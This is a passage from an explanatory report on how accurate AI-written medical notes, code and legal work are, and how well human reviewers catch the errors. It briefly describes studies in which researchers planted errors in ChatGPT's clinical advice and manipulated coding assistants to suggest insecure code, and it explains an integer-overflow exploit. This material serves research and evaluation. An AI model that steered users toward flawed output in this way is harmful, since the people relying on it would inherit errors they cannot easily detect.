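Small and colleagues call this the first evidence that AI drafts may lead hurried doctors to make more documentation errors. The residents may have trusted the AI text too much, but the study doesn't show whether they did, because nobody counted the errors before editing. If the AI drafts started with two errors each and the doctors' texts with one, and the residents removed half of the errors from both, the AI versions would still have twice as many.

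The edited AI summaries were also more complete, and the senior doctors rated the two versions about equal overall. Busy doctors often leave information out of the discharge summaries they write by hand, so a hospital that switched to edited AI drafts might have fewer omissions but more inaccuracies. Whether patients would be safer depends on which errors do more harm, and the researchers did not assess harm.

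The drafts came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now very old. Because those models could not read a long record at once, the software gave them summaries of summaries, which often put events in the wrong order. Newer models do not need this workaround. The time limits may also have caused the residents to leave more errors.

### Whether editing improves the draft

Two other experiments had AI drafts rated before and after doctors edited them. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, asked 17 eye doctors at Kyoto University Hospital to write discharge summaries and referral letters for six invented patients. Eight edited AI drafts and nine wrote from scratch, using similar templates. Specialists who did not know how each document was produced rated the edited drafts highest in most categories and the unedited drafts lowest.

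Review therefore made a real difference in Kyoto, but working from AI drafts did not clearly save time. Doctors with the drafts were about a minute faster on summaries and about a minute slower on referral letters, and either difference could have been chance. The model was small and chosen for speed, and the hospital department had helped develop the software.

In a South Korean experiment, editing made AI-drafted medical notes less complete. According to the urgent-care journal JUCM, six emergency doctors worked on 50 patient cases, writing 300 notes manually and producing another 300 by editing AI drafts. On a five-point scale, the edited notes scored 4.38 for correctness and the manual notes 4.20. For completeness, the unedited drafts scored 4.34, the edited notes 4.23 and the manual notes 4.03. The doctors may have cut relevant details along with irrelevant ones.

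These ratings show that AI drafts reviewed by doctors can be better than what doctors write alone, which is the comparison that matters to a hospital choosing between the two. The ratings do not measure what share of errors the doctors caught.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and so accept its mistakes. A doctor has to decide what the patient's symptoms mean when she writes a note, but she can agree with a finished draft without making that decision.

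Training does not remove this tendency. In a trial described in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers planted clinically significant errors in the advice given to one group, while a control group received correct advice. The group with the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the average difference probably understates the effect on those who did.

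*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the trial took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The trial compared bad AI advice with good AI advice, so it shows that doctors did not catch all the errors, but not whether they would have done better without AI. An assistant that is usually right can improve the average diagnosis even if doctors sometimes follow its wrong advice.

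Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists possible causes of automation bias, including fatigue during long shifts, overconfidence in technology and diffusion of responsibility. For example, a doctor may assume the vendor has tested the software while the vendor assumes the doctor will check each note.

*For the record*, a review of AI scribes in dentistry and other healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of a language model's errors. Speech-recognition software often produces a word that makes no sense in its sentence, which alerts the reader, but a language model's mistakes usually fit the sentence.

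Reviewers also need something to compare the text with. The emergency doctors who removed most of the unsupported additions had seen the children and could consult their records. Doctors reading about unfamiliar research lack this advantage. Yesil reported in *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (2026) that such doctors in another trial were ready to act on research abstracts that AI had made up.

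Automation bias differs from moral hazard because the reviewer is not deliberately careless. Making her liable for missed errors gives her a reason to spend longer on each draft but does not help her recognize an error that looks right to her.

### When errors become rare

As AI makes fewer errors, reviewers may become less likely to notice the ones that remain. People searching images for a target tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Reviewers of AI drafts face similar conditions when errors are rare, though the size of the effect may differ because reading a medical note is a different task from searching images.

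Suppose a doctor reviews 20 notes a day. If 3% contain an error, she encounters one about every two days. If 0.3% do, she encounters one about every 17 working days, and if she catches only half of them, she finds one about every seven weeks. She finds nothing wrong in nearly every note, so she has little reason to keep reading closely.

Losing concentration is separate from the clinic's decision in the earlier example to stop reviewing because the expected benefit no longer covered the cost. A doctor who wants to find every error, and has time to, can still lose concentration.

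A better tool usually leaves fewer errors even if reviewers become less careful. In the children's emergency department, 20 of the 44 errors remained after review. If a new model made fewer than 20 errors of the same kinds, the final papers would contain fewer errors even if the doctors caught none of them. Errors are most likely to increase when a tool improves slightly and reviewers become much less careful. If the model made 35 errors and doctors caught only a third of them, about 23 would remain, more than the current 20.

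Experiments may overstate how many errors reviewers catch in practice, because participants often see more errors than they would at work and may know they are in a study. The emergency drafts contained about three errors of the two counted kinds for every four patients, which gave doctors frequent reminders to be careful.

### Why omissions are harder to find

A reviewer can find fabrications by checking whether each statement in the draft is true. To find omissions, she has to go through the source and decide whether the draft should have included each fact. If a patient's record contains 200 facts and the draft contains 20 statements, checking for fabrications takes 20 comparisons and checking for omissions takes up to 200. Checking for omissions also takes more judgment, because most of the 200 facts do not belong in the draft.

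A doctor who remembers the visit can avoid much of this work, which may be why physicians caught omissions about as often as factual mistakes in the experiment that Fox and colleagues cite. *For the record* concludes from simulation studies that omissions may be particularly hard to identify. Doctors in the simulations might have known less about the case, which would reconcile the two findings, but this is a guess. Memory is less helpful to a lawyer reviewing a brief, because she cannot notice that a precedent is missing if she has never read it.

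### Programmers and security holes

Software experiments measure detection less directly. They usually compare the security of finished programs written with and without AI, so they show the combined effect of the tool's errors and the programmer's corrections.

The best-known result, now mainly of historical interest, comes from *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022). Participants with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Those who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their prompts wrote more secure code. According to *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026), the study had 47 participants and used OpenAI's codex-davinci-002.

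A larger experiment with newer tools did not find the same harm. For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) hired 159 programmers through a freelancing website to build part of a web application in which users could register, log in and manage a list of links. The programmers used either no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid version. Two researchers independently checked every program for common security flaws and ran two automatic scanners.

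The three groups' code did not differ significantly in security. More experienced programmers wrote more secure code, and Gemini did not make up for a lack of experience. Code written with the paid version was not significantly more secure than code written with the free one, and programmers did not trust the paid version significantly more.

The researchers planned the sample to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small one. They also told every participant to pay attention to security. A hotel owner who orders a booking system may not think to ask for that. Andročec (2026) found in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* that adding security requirements to the request reduced the problems that scanners reported by about a third with two coding agents from 2026.

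Jost and colleagues summarize earlier experiments, which also had mixed results. In one with 58 students, those who used AI produced at most 10% more security bugs than the others. In another with 25 students and professionals, AI users' code was more secure on a harder problem and about equally secure on an easier one. Perry and colleagues' result therefore does not justify a general claim that AI makes programs less secure.

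There is better evidence that programmers accept insecure suggestions from coding tools. Jost and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment in which 30 professionals worked with coding tools, some of which researchers had manipulated to suggest insecure code. Those with a manipulated tool were more likely to write insecure programs. As in the trial with planted errors in medical advice, the reviewers' expertise was not enough to remove the errors.

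Distrust alone may not help reviewers much either. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* summarizes an interview study in which developers distrusted the security of AI code but rarely found problems in it. The code may have been better than they feared, or they may have missed its flaws. Developers cannot tell which from experience alone, because their reviews would rarely find problems in either case.

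### Whether links to sources solve the problem

Software could make reviewing easier by linking each statement in a draft to its source. After its study, NYU Langone linked every fact in its AI-written summaries to the original clinical note, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*. A doctor who doubts a statement no longer has to search the whole record for its source.

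Links should help most with errors that a reviewer already suspects. They help less with a wrong abbreviation that looks normal, because the doctor has no reason to click. If a summary contains 30 statements and each takes ten seconds to check, checking them all takes five minutes, but the residents had only three minutes for each text. Links may also increase automation bias if reviewers treat their presence as proof that the statements are correct.

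Links don't help reviewers catch omissions, since a missing statement has no link. Software could instead highlight the parts of the record that the draft did not use. But if the draft uses 20 of 200 facts, the reviewer still has 180 to consider. The software could rank them by importance, although a model that left out the breathlessness as unimportant might also rank it near the bottom.

NYU Langone's study used drafts without the links, so its published results do not show whether the links work. The hospital planned a randomized trial that would measure the effect of the summary tool as a whole by giving it to only some clinicians. To measure the effect of the links, researchers would have to give all reviewers the same drafts but show the links to only half of the reviewers.

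A hospital can measure its own reviewers' performance if it keeps the unedited drafts. Yesil recommends comparing the drafts with the final records to find the errors that reviewers missed. This takes a lot of work when errors are rare. To estimate a detection rate of about 55% to within ten percentage points, an auditor needs about 95 errors. If 3% of notes contain one, that means auditing about 3,200 notes. Planting errors in a sample of drafts would take far less work, but the hospital would have to remove every planted error that the doctors miss before anyone relies on the note.

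## Audits of AI-written medical notes

How much reviewers' missed errors matter depends on how many errors the AI drafts contain. *One note in three*, an August 2026 census by Fox and colleagues, provides the most detailed count. The researchers ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes. British clinicians treated actors in 57 of the consultations, 45 were simulated American clinic visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40. No real patients took part. The scribes produced 565 notes, since one product wrote two versions of each.

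### How the census counted errors

An AI model read each note twelve times. On eleven passes it looked for one particular kind of error, such as a wrong dose, and on the last it looked for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two models from different companies then checked each of these against the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject it if they could justify doing so. A third model settled disagreements. This process confirmed 618 findings, about one in ten. Several passes could find the same mistake, so the researchers estimate that the findings represent about 265 distinct errors.

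Clinicians then checked small samples. A doctor who co-wrote the study agreed with 20 of 21 findings, and an outside clinician agreed with all 12 in a separate sample. The samples also included 13 possible errors that the models had rejected, and the clinicians judged all of them genuine. Either the models rejected many real errors, or clinicians tend to agree when shown a possible error. The samples are too small and one-sided to tell which.

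Some of the errors could affect treatment. In one consultation, the doctor told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note recorded half that dose. In another, about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, but the note listed an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed that note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

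The aspirin allergy is a fabrication. The paracetamol error is a distortion, meaning that someone discussed the matter but the note records it incorrectly. Distortions made up a third of the findings, additions such as fabrications 29%, and omissions 23%.

### What "one note in three" means

At least one finding survived review in 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%). To learn how much this rate depended on the strict instructions, Fox and colleagues compared four ways of reviewing the same possible errors in 115 of the notes.

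| Reviewer | Instructions | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Harsher model alone | Reject if defensible | 27.8% |
| Gentler model alone | Reject if defensible | 54.8% |
| Both models, with a tiebreak | Reject if defensible | 27.8% |
| Harsher model alone | Keep whatever a reasonable reviewer would want corrected | 96.5% |

The first and last rows use the same model, so the instructions alone raised the share from 28% to 97%. "One note in three" is therefore the share of drafts with an error that could not be dismissed despite a determined attempt. Nearly all the drafts contained something, even if minor or arguable, that a reasonable reviewer might want to correct before signing.

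The rate also depended on the choice of consultations. It was 43% for the recorded British consultations but only 18% for the invented ones that the researchers had filled with traps. The scribes had no access to a patient record and often made up a name, a sex or a date that a clinic's software might have supplied. Excluding those errors lowers the rate to 24.8%.

Nobody edited the drafts, so the census does not show how many errors would have reached a patient's record. Clinicians did not write notes on the same consultations, so it also cannot show whether switching to an AI scribe would give a clinic more errors or fewer.

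Fox and colleagues work at Composo and build commercial tools for evaluating AI, so they have an interest in buyers worrying about errors. None of the three scribes is theirs, and they published their instructions, the models' verdicts and the evidence from the transcripts, so others can check the findings. They did not name the products, so a buyer can learn that one scribe had errors in 21% of its notes and the others in 40% and 42%, but not which product had which error rate. The researchers also warn against ranking the products, partly because one received transcripts and the others received audio.

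A hospital could run the same audit on its own scribe. The AI models cost about 530 dollars for the whole census, or roughly 94 cents per note, which is trivial for a buyer the size of Ontario's procurement agency. But a small audit gives only a rough estimate. With 115 notes, the plausible range for the error rate was 21% to 37%, too wide to distinguish two products whose error rates differ by ten percentage points.

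### What doctors report about their own notes

Most hospitals that try an AI scribe ask its users about errors instead of auditing the notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in the summer of 2024. The 31 doctors who volunteered produced 7,545 notes with a scribe and rated 356 of the drafts, or 4.7%.

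The doctors reported omissions in 18% of the drafts, fabrications in 11.5%, and real information from the visit that the scribe had misattributed or included by accident in 9.3%. About two-thirds of the drafts raised no concerns. In 19 drafts (5.3%), a doctor found an error that could have posed a serious risk if left uncorrected. One draft wrongly stated that a patient had diabetes, and another included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin.

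These results are similar to those of the census, which found omissions in 15.4% of notes and some error in about a third. The similarity does not confirm either number, because the census's overall error rate could have been almost anywhere between 28% and 97% under a different standard.

A doctor can also spot omissions that no transcript would reveal, because she knows what she noticed during the examination but never said aloud. But she works from memory, typically about four hours after the visit in the Davis pilot, while an independent auditor can check the transcript line by line. The doctors in the pilot were early adopters, and most rated fewer notes than the researchers had asked for.

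Doctors can report only the errors they notice, which is the biggest weakness of using self-reports to detect lemons. If a scribe's errors became harder to notice, the reported error rate would fall even if the true rate stayed the same. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study in which clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of AI notes, while an automated reviewer flagged 24.4% of the same notes. Some of the extra flags may have been false alarms, but probably not all.

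*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) assessed safety in a Hawaiian medical group by asking clinicians to rate their own notes. Like some other pilots, it did not count errors. The clinicians gave 87% of 494 notes one of the top two scores for accuracy and submitted 21% without edits. An unedited note may have been correct, or the clinician may have missed its errors.

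### The comparison closest to a test for lemons

To find lemons, researchers need to know both how good each piece of work is and how good it looks to the people who use it. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) measured both for 100 hospital stays at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Each stay had one summary written by a physician and another drafted from the hospital's notes by GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023. Four doctors from a group of 22 compared each pair without knowing which summary was which.

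Reviewers rated the AI and physician summaries about equally, at 3.67 and 3.77 out of 5 respectively, and showed no clear preference. Yet the AI summaries averaged 2.91 errors each, 60% more than the physicians' 1.82. Omissions account for most of the difference, averaging 1.75 per AI summary and 0.86 per physician summary. Fabrications were rare in both, and the small difference in their frequency could have been chance.

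A hospital that asked its doctors which summaries they preferred would have found no reason to pay more for the ones with fewer errors, and Akerlof expected good work to disappear under that condition. But two of the four doctors who rated each pair had just checked both summaries for errors against the patient's full record. They knew about the errors and may have decided that the AI's clearer, more concise writing made up for them. They did rate the AI summaries as more likely to cause harm overall, though both kinds averaged less than 1 on a scale from 0 to 7.

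A more direct test would use only readers who don't have the patient's record, such as the family doctor who receives the summary, and measure whether they would pay more for one version. It would also need a newer model, since GPT-4 Turbo is outdated and its 60% gap may not apply to current systems.

UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes another blinded comparison, a Veterans Health Administration study in which 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits. Thirty raters scored the human notes higher in every case. According to The Hospitalist, the gap was widest for a patient with back pain, at 43.8 to 20.3 on a 50-point scale. When readers can easily see that a scribe's notes are this bad, a clinic can stop buying it, so the lemons problem is smaller. But the clinicians did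 not face the pressures of a real clinic, which may have widened the gap. Contracts with the vendors also kept the researchers from interpreting the results for individual products, so buyers again could not learn which scribes to avoid.

### Studies in which AI notes did as well or better

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports a South Korean experiment in which unedited AI drafts of emergency notes scored 4.45 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 4.38 for edited drafts and 4.20 for handwritten notes. The researchers used a small model, built on Meta's Llama 3, that they had trained on 592 of the hospital's cases. The software cut the median writing time from about 70 seconds to 32.

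The advantage in correctness is less certain than the time savings. The three raters often disagreed about correctness, with a reliability score of 0.39 out of a possible 1. They also saw each AI draft six times, once for each doctor who edited it. When Song and colleagues counted only the ratings from the first time the raters saw each draft, the edited notes scored 4.75 and the handwritten ones 4.69. The doctors also already knew the cases when they edited the drafts, because they had first written notes on the same patients by hand. Still, nearly equal correctness in half the writing time is a good result for the AI.

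A separate audit of the 50 drafts found six omissions and one fabrication, a record of procedures that nobody had performed. The doctors who wrote by hand left out the same six items 58% of the time, so many of them probably did not consider those items important. Five of the six doctors deleted the fabrication when they edited the draft, and the least experienced one left it in.

Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a ten-week pilot in a working hospital unit in 2025. Each morning, 11 doctors received AI-written summaries for their patients, which they could use or ignore. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, the software ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the doctors used its text in 57% of 384 discharges.

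The doctors gave feedback on 100 summaries. They found omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and fabrications in only 2, and considered 88 harmless even without editing. They rated one as likely to cause moderate harm because it didn't mention that a patient had already finished a course of antibiotics. Independent reviewers later decided this summary posed no risk. AI summaries could also include information a busy doctor didn't know. One of the Stanford doctors said a summary drew attention to a patient's anemia, which was important for the patient's family doctor to know about.

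This is encouraging evidence from real care with a fairly recent model, but it comes from self-reports about a tool that Stanford built. The doctors commented on 40% of the summaries they used and only 7% of those they did not use, which may have included the worst drafts. Nobody reported severe harm, but with 100 summaries, the true rate could be as high as 3%. The doctors also believed the tool saved them more than ten minutes per summary, while computer logs showed a saving of at most three. If they misjudged the time saved by that much, they may also have misjudged the errors.

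### Errors in notes that people write

Clinics that reject AI scribes still get notes with errors. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* compared recordings of 49 visits at US Department of Veterans Affairs clinics with the notes that 11 clinicians wrote afterwards. The notes omitted most of the issues that patients had raised. A doctor typing the note might also have left out the breathlessness that the patient's AI scribe omitted.

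Nearly half of the clinicians' notes also included information that the researchers could not verify from the recording. Some of it may have been true, since a doctor can notice swelling without saying so. Reviewers still gave the notes more than 4 out of 5 on every quality measure except thoroughness. Notes can therefore receive high ratings despite many omissions, whether a person or a program writes them.

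A buyer needs to know the difference between the error rates of AI-written and physician-written notes. In one vendor's comparison, which Fox and colleagues cite, reviewers found fabrications in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits. Switching to AI therefore added 11 notes with fabrications per 100, but a buyer who saw only the AI rate would blame the AI for all 31.

That difference seems to vary with the kind of visit and the measure. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* compared AI notes with those of human scribes across 710 emergency visits. The AI notes were about as good for adults but worse for children. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a trial at an outpatient clinic, AI notes scored 37.1 out of 40 and clinicians' notes on the same appointments scored 34.6. The AI notes scored higher mainly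 because they were more thorough and better organized. They scored slightly lower for accuracy, but with only 18 pairs of notes, that may have been chance.

### Why error rates differ so much between studies

Published rates of fabrication in AI medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies. The lowest rate matches that in an early benchmark, *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). Doctors examined 12,999 sentences from 18 versions of a note-writing system and found fabrications in 1.47% of the sentences in the notes. They also found omissions at a rate of 3.45%, measured as a share of the sentences in the transcripts.

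Asgari and colleagues say they reduced major errors below the rates that earlier studies reported for human notes. That comparison is weak because the earlier studies may have applied a different standard. All seven researchers list an affiliation with the vendor Tortus AI, and one also works for a London hospital trust.

An error rate of 1.47% per sentence is not directly comparable to a rate of one in three notes. If each sentence has a 1.47% chance of containing a fabrication, and errors occur independently, 36% of notes with 30 sentences will contain at least one. Real errors probably cluster in difficult consultations, which would lower that share. Even so, two vendors with equally good products could truthfully advertise very different error rates if one counted sentences and the other counted notes.

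| Study | Who looked for errors | What the study counted | Result for AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | AI models, with clinicians checking samples | Notes with any error | 31.3% |
| Taylor and colleagues | The doctors who used the scribe | Notes with an omission | 18% |
| Asgari and colleagues | Doctors | Sentences with a fabrication | 1.47% |
| UCSF study | Two blinded hospital doctors per stay | Errors per summary | 2.91 |
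| Song and colleagues | The researchers | Omissions and fabrications per draft | 0.14 |
| Stanford University | The doctors who received the summaries | Summaries with an omission | 25% |

Differences between the tasks explain part of the spread. The Korean notes took about a minute to write by hand, while the UCSF summaries covered stays of three to six days, so there was far more to omit by mistake. Longer notes also contain more claims that could be wrong. In *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026), AI notes averaged 36.9 factual claims and clinicians' notes averaged 19.1. If 2% of the claims in both were false, the AI notes would contain almost twice as many errors per note.

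The number of omissions an audit finds is particularly sensitive to its counting rules. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors in three earlier audits but only 23% in the census. Fox and colleagues examined 40 of the omissions their models had rejected and found that in ten cases the supposedly missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. An auditor who expects to find an allergy in the allergy section would count it as missing if the note mentions it only under the patient's history.

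Replacing counts with overall quality scores does not solve the problem. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which two people rated each of 220 emergency notes on a widely used scale. The correlation between their scores was 0.07, so one person's score barely helped predict the other's.

A buyer can avoid most of these problems by having the same reviewers check notes of the same consultations written by competing AI scribes and by humans. The reviewers should not know who or what wrote each note. The error rates would still depend on the reviewers' standard, but that standard would be the same for every note.

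### What is known about harm to patients

Counting errors is easier than finding out whether they harmed patients. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of AI medical summaries, and only one of those studies analyzed risks to patient safety. Reviewers in the audits described here judged how much harm an error could do, but were not asked whether it had done any.

The doctors' estimates of how often the errors could cause harm differ as much as their error counts. The Stanford doctors considered one summary in 100 likely to cause more than mild harm, and the Davis doctors found potentially serious errors in about one draft in 19. The Hospitalist describes a 2025 test of five AI scribes in which researchers found that each case had, on average, three errors that could cause moderate to severe harm.

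The UCSF study is more useful here because the same reviewers judged both kinds of summary. They scored six of the AI's errors and five of the physicians' as potentially causing permanent harm. All but one of these 11 errors were omissions. The AI summaries contained 60% more errors than the physicians' summaries but about as many of the worst ones, at least in a sample of this size.

To measure actual harm, researchers would have to follow many patients. If one handwritten note in 1,000 leads to harm and AI doubles this to two, a study would need about 23,500 notes of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Hawaiian pilot alone produced more than 25,000 AI notes in three months, so there are enough notes. It is harder to trace an injury back to a sentence in a note, or to a symptom that the note left out.

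## Expert tests of AI-written code, legal work and research

Auditors of medical notes often disagree about what counts as an error. Code is easier to judge because testers can attack a program and see whether the attack works. For legal work and research, testers mostly have to rely on experts who read the work closely.

### How a program can pass its tests and still be insecure

Programmers usually test software by running it on sample inputs and comparing the results with what they expect. This reveals a flaw only if one of the samples triggers it, and attackers choose inputs that ordinary users would never enter.

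For example, a user might enter how many numbers to store, and the program reserves four bytes of memory for each, so ten numbers get 40 bytes. A tester who tries 10, 1,000 and a million numbers sees nothing wrong. But if the program does this multiplication in 32 bits, it cannot represent anything above 4,294,967,295, and the count starts again from zero, like a car's odometer. An attacker who enters 1,073,741,825 needs 4,294,967,300 bytes, which the program records as 4. It reserves room for one number and writes the others over whatever comes next in memory, which can crash the program or let the attacker take control of it.

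Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, searched for flaws like this with a solver, a program that checks whether any input meets a given condition and, if so, supplies one. They gave seven AI models the same 500 requests for security-sensitive code, such as functions that reserve memory, protect passwords or query a database. Their software flagged 55.8% of the 3,500 resulting programs. The solver produced values that would trigger 1,055 of the flaws.

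The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral Large, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout. None was among the strongest available even when the study appeared in April 2026. The flagged share ranged from 48.4% for Gemini to 62.4% for GPT-4o. It varied more by task, from 25% for cryptography to 87% for integer arithmetic.

Such a proof holds only under its assumptions. The solver assumed 32-bit arithmetic, but most current computers calculate memory sizes in 64 bits, where the attacker's request above would give the right answer. Blain and Noiseux also tried to exploit seven flaws they had chosen. Six attempts worked, including a database attack that extracted a made-up card number, and the programming language blocked the seventh. They founded the company whose tool did the flagging, so they have an interest in high numbers.

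Six widely used security tools missed 97.8% of the proven flaws in an earlier round of the study, which used 50 requests and five models. The solver proved flaws in 90 programs, and the tools were credited with catching two, but in both cases the tool had flagged a different problem in the same code. The tools look for known dangerous patterns or follow data through a program, and they do not calculate what happens when a multiplication overflows. The 97.8% figure therefore applies to flaws that this solver is good at proving, and the miss rate for security flaws in general could be much lower.

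Scanners also did badly in a broader test. *SPLASH* (2026) reports that they flagged 15% of insecure AI-written programs and 12% of secure ones. If half of all programs are insecure, a clean scan lowers the chance that a program is insecure from 50% to 49%. A hotel owner who gets a clean scan from the developer therefore learns almost nothing about whether the booking system is secure.

### Models that review their own code

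Blain and Noiseux also returned the programs with proven flaws to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models identified 70 of 89 (78.7%) as vulnerable. GPT-4o identified 12 of 18, and Mistral Large identified all 17. Blain and Noiseux conclude that models can identify these flaws but do not use that ability when writing code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, describes an early study that found the same with ChatGPT.

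But the models had no secure programs to review, so a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100%. This could happen in practice. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, had an AI reviewer examine nine office scripts and list up to five vulnerabilities in each. It listed five for every script, 45 in all. Perhaps every script had at least five, but a reviewer that always reaches the limit cannot help a buyer tell good code from bad.

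Suppose 30 of 100 programs are insecure, and a review flags 24 of them along with half of the 70 secure ones. The developer then has 59 warnings to investigate, 35 of them false, and six insecure programs get no warning. The review may still be worth buying if it is cheap, but a client should not mistake it for a specialist's security check.

Models can also repair some of the problems a review finds. In *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026), four Claude models revised their programs after an AI review. Scanners then reported 42% fewer problems on average, or 57% fewer when the models were also given the scanners' first results. The 57% figure probably overstates the benefit, since the same scanners were used to guide the repairs and to check them. Between 15% and 22% of repairs introduced a new kind of problem.

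### Whether newer models write more secure code

Andročec describes an early test in which about 40% of 1,689 programs written by GitHub Copilot were vulnerable. The strongest models of 2026 can do far better. In *SPLASH*, 24–60% of the working programs from 11 open models were insecure, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 5 and 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on a smaller set of 80 tasks. But about a third of the working solutions from coding agents, which can edit files and run commands, were insecure.

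Asking the same model for several versions of a program offers little protection against insecure code. In *SPLASH*, when one version was insecure, the others usually were too.

Surikov's scanners also reported more problems in code from a newer model, with an average of 1.44 per program for Claude Sonnet 5 and 1.09 for the older Sonnet 4.6. This is weak evidence that newer models do not always write safer code, because scanners were poor at separating secure from insecure code in *SPLASH*.

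The results are much worse in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), which contains 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. Each request describes what the code should do without mentioning security. Six leading agents wrote code that worked on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was also secure on only 25.1%, so at least about two-thirds of its working programs were insecure. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) calls this difference the "functionality-security gap".

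The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference from the 6% and 8% in *SPLASH*. Every task in the benchmark comes from a place where real software had a vulnerability, so the programmers who wrote the original code would have failed there too. The benchmark shows that leading agents write vulnerable code where people have done so before, but it cannot show that they do so more often than people.

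Jost and colleagues' experiment with freelance programmers and the experiment with 58 students found little or no difference between people who used AI and people who didn't. *Beyond Passing Tests* also describes a study that put Copilot in situations where human programmers had introduced vulnerabilities. Copilot repeated the flaw more often than it wrote the fix, but less consistently than a person would. The hotel owner therefore had a lemons problem before AI, and switching to AI code would not necessarily make it worse.

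### Invented cases and misdescribed ones

Lawyers first heard about AI errors through court filings that cited fake cases. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed decisions and quotations that ChatGPT had invented. A reader can find such errors by looking up each citation.

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) calls invented cases "the simplest failure". A real case may come from a court whose decisions do not bind the court hearing the dispute, a later court may have overruled it, or it may not support the sentence that cites it. A lawyer has to read the case and know the surrounding law to detect these problems.

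Researchers have the same problem with their own citations. Blain and Noiseux cite the experiment with 58 students to show that people who accepted AI suggestions without review introduced more vulnerabilities. *Decalage* (2026) cites it to show that critical bugs increased by at most 10%, which sounds less alarming. Anyone can confirm in a minute that the experiment exists, but they would have to read it carefully to decide which summary is fair.

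Legal research tools search a database of real cases before they answer, so they hallucinate less, but they still used to make many errors. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) cites tests at Stanford by Magesh and colleagues in which leading tools produced hallucinated content more than 17% of the time. General chatbots had done far worse on questions about federal court cases, with rates of 58% to 88% in a 2024 study cited by *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026). Both results are now out of date, though prominent law firms were still filing hallucinated material in April 2026.

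Current error rates are harder to establish. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) explains that general fact-checking methods do not always work for legal answers, and that tools with a search step are harder to evaluate than a language model alone because a wrong answer may come from a bad search or from a misreading of the right case.

Checking that cited cases exist becomes a less useful test of a brief's quality as AI tools stop inventing cases. Suppose that an AI-drafted brief has 30 citations, of which three are invented and three are real but misdescribed. Looking up each case exposes the three invented ones, which are half of the errors. A better tool invents none and misdescribes two, so the brief has a third as many errors, but a lookup finds none of them. To find them, a lawyer has to read the cases, and reading all 30 takes ten hours at 20 minutes per case.

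The number of citations is not a reliable sign of quality either. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a law graduate checked the laws and precedents that three older models cited in bar exam answers. With the simplest prompt, 34.7% of o3's 681 citations were false, compared with 11.7% of GPT-4o's 103. A client would probably have found o3's answers better researched, and they did contain almost five times as many genuine citations.

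### Experiments with lawyers and law students

A test of an AI tool alone leaves out the person who corrects its work. In 2024, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave 59 law students drafting assignments. Those with access to GPT-4 worked much faster, and the quality of their work changed little or not at all, according to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). That paper also describes an experiment in which AI highlighting cut the time 206 law students spent working with legal complaints by 30%, with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. One likely reason is that a careful reader has to check a summary against the original text, which a highlight leads them to directly.

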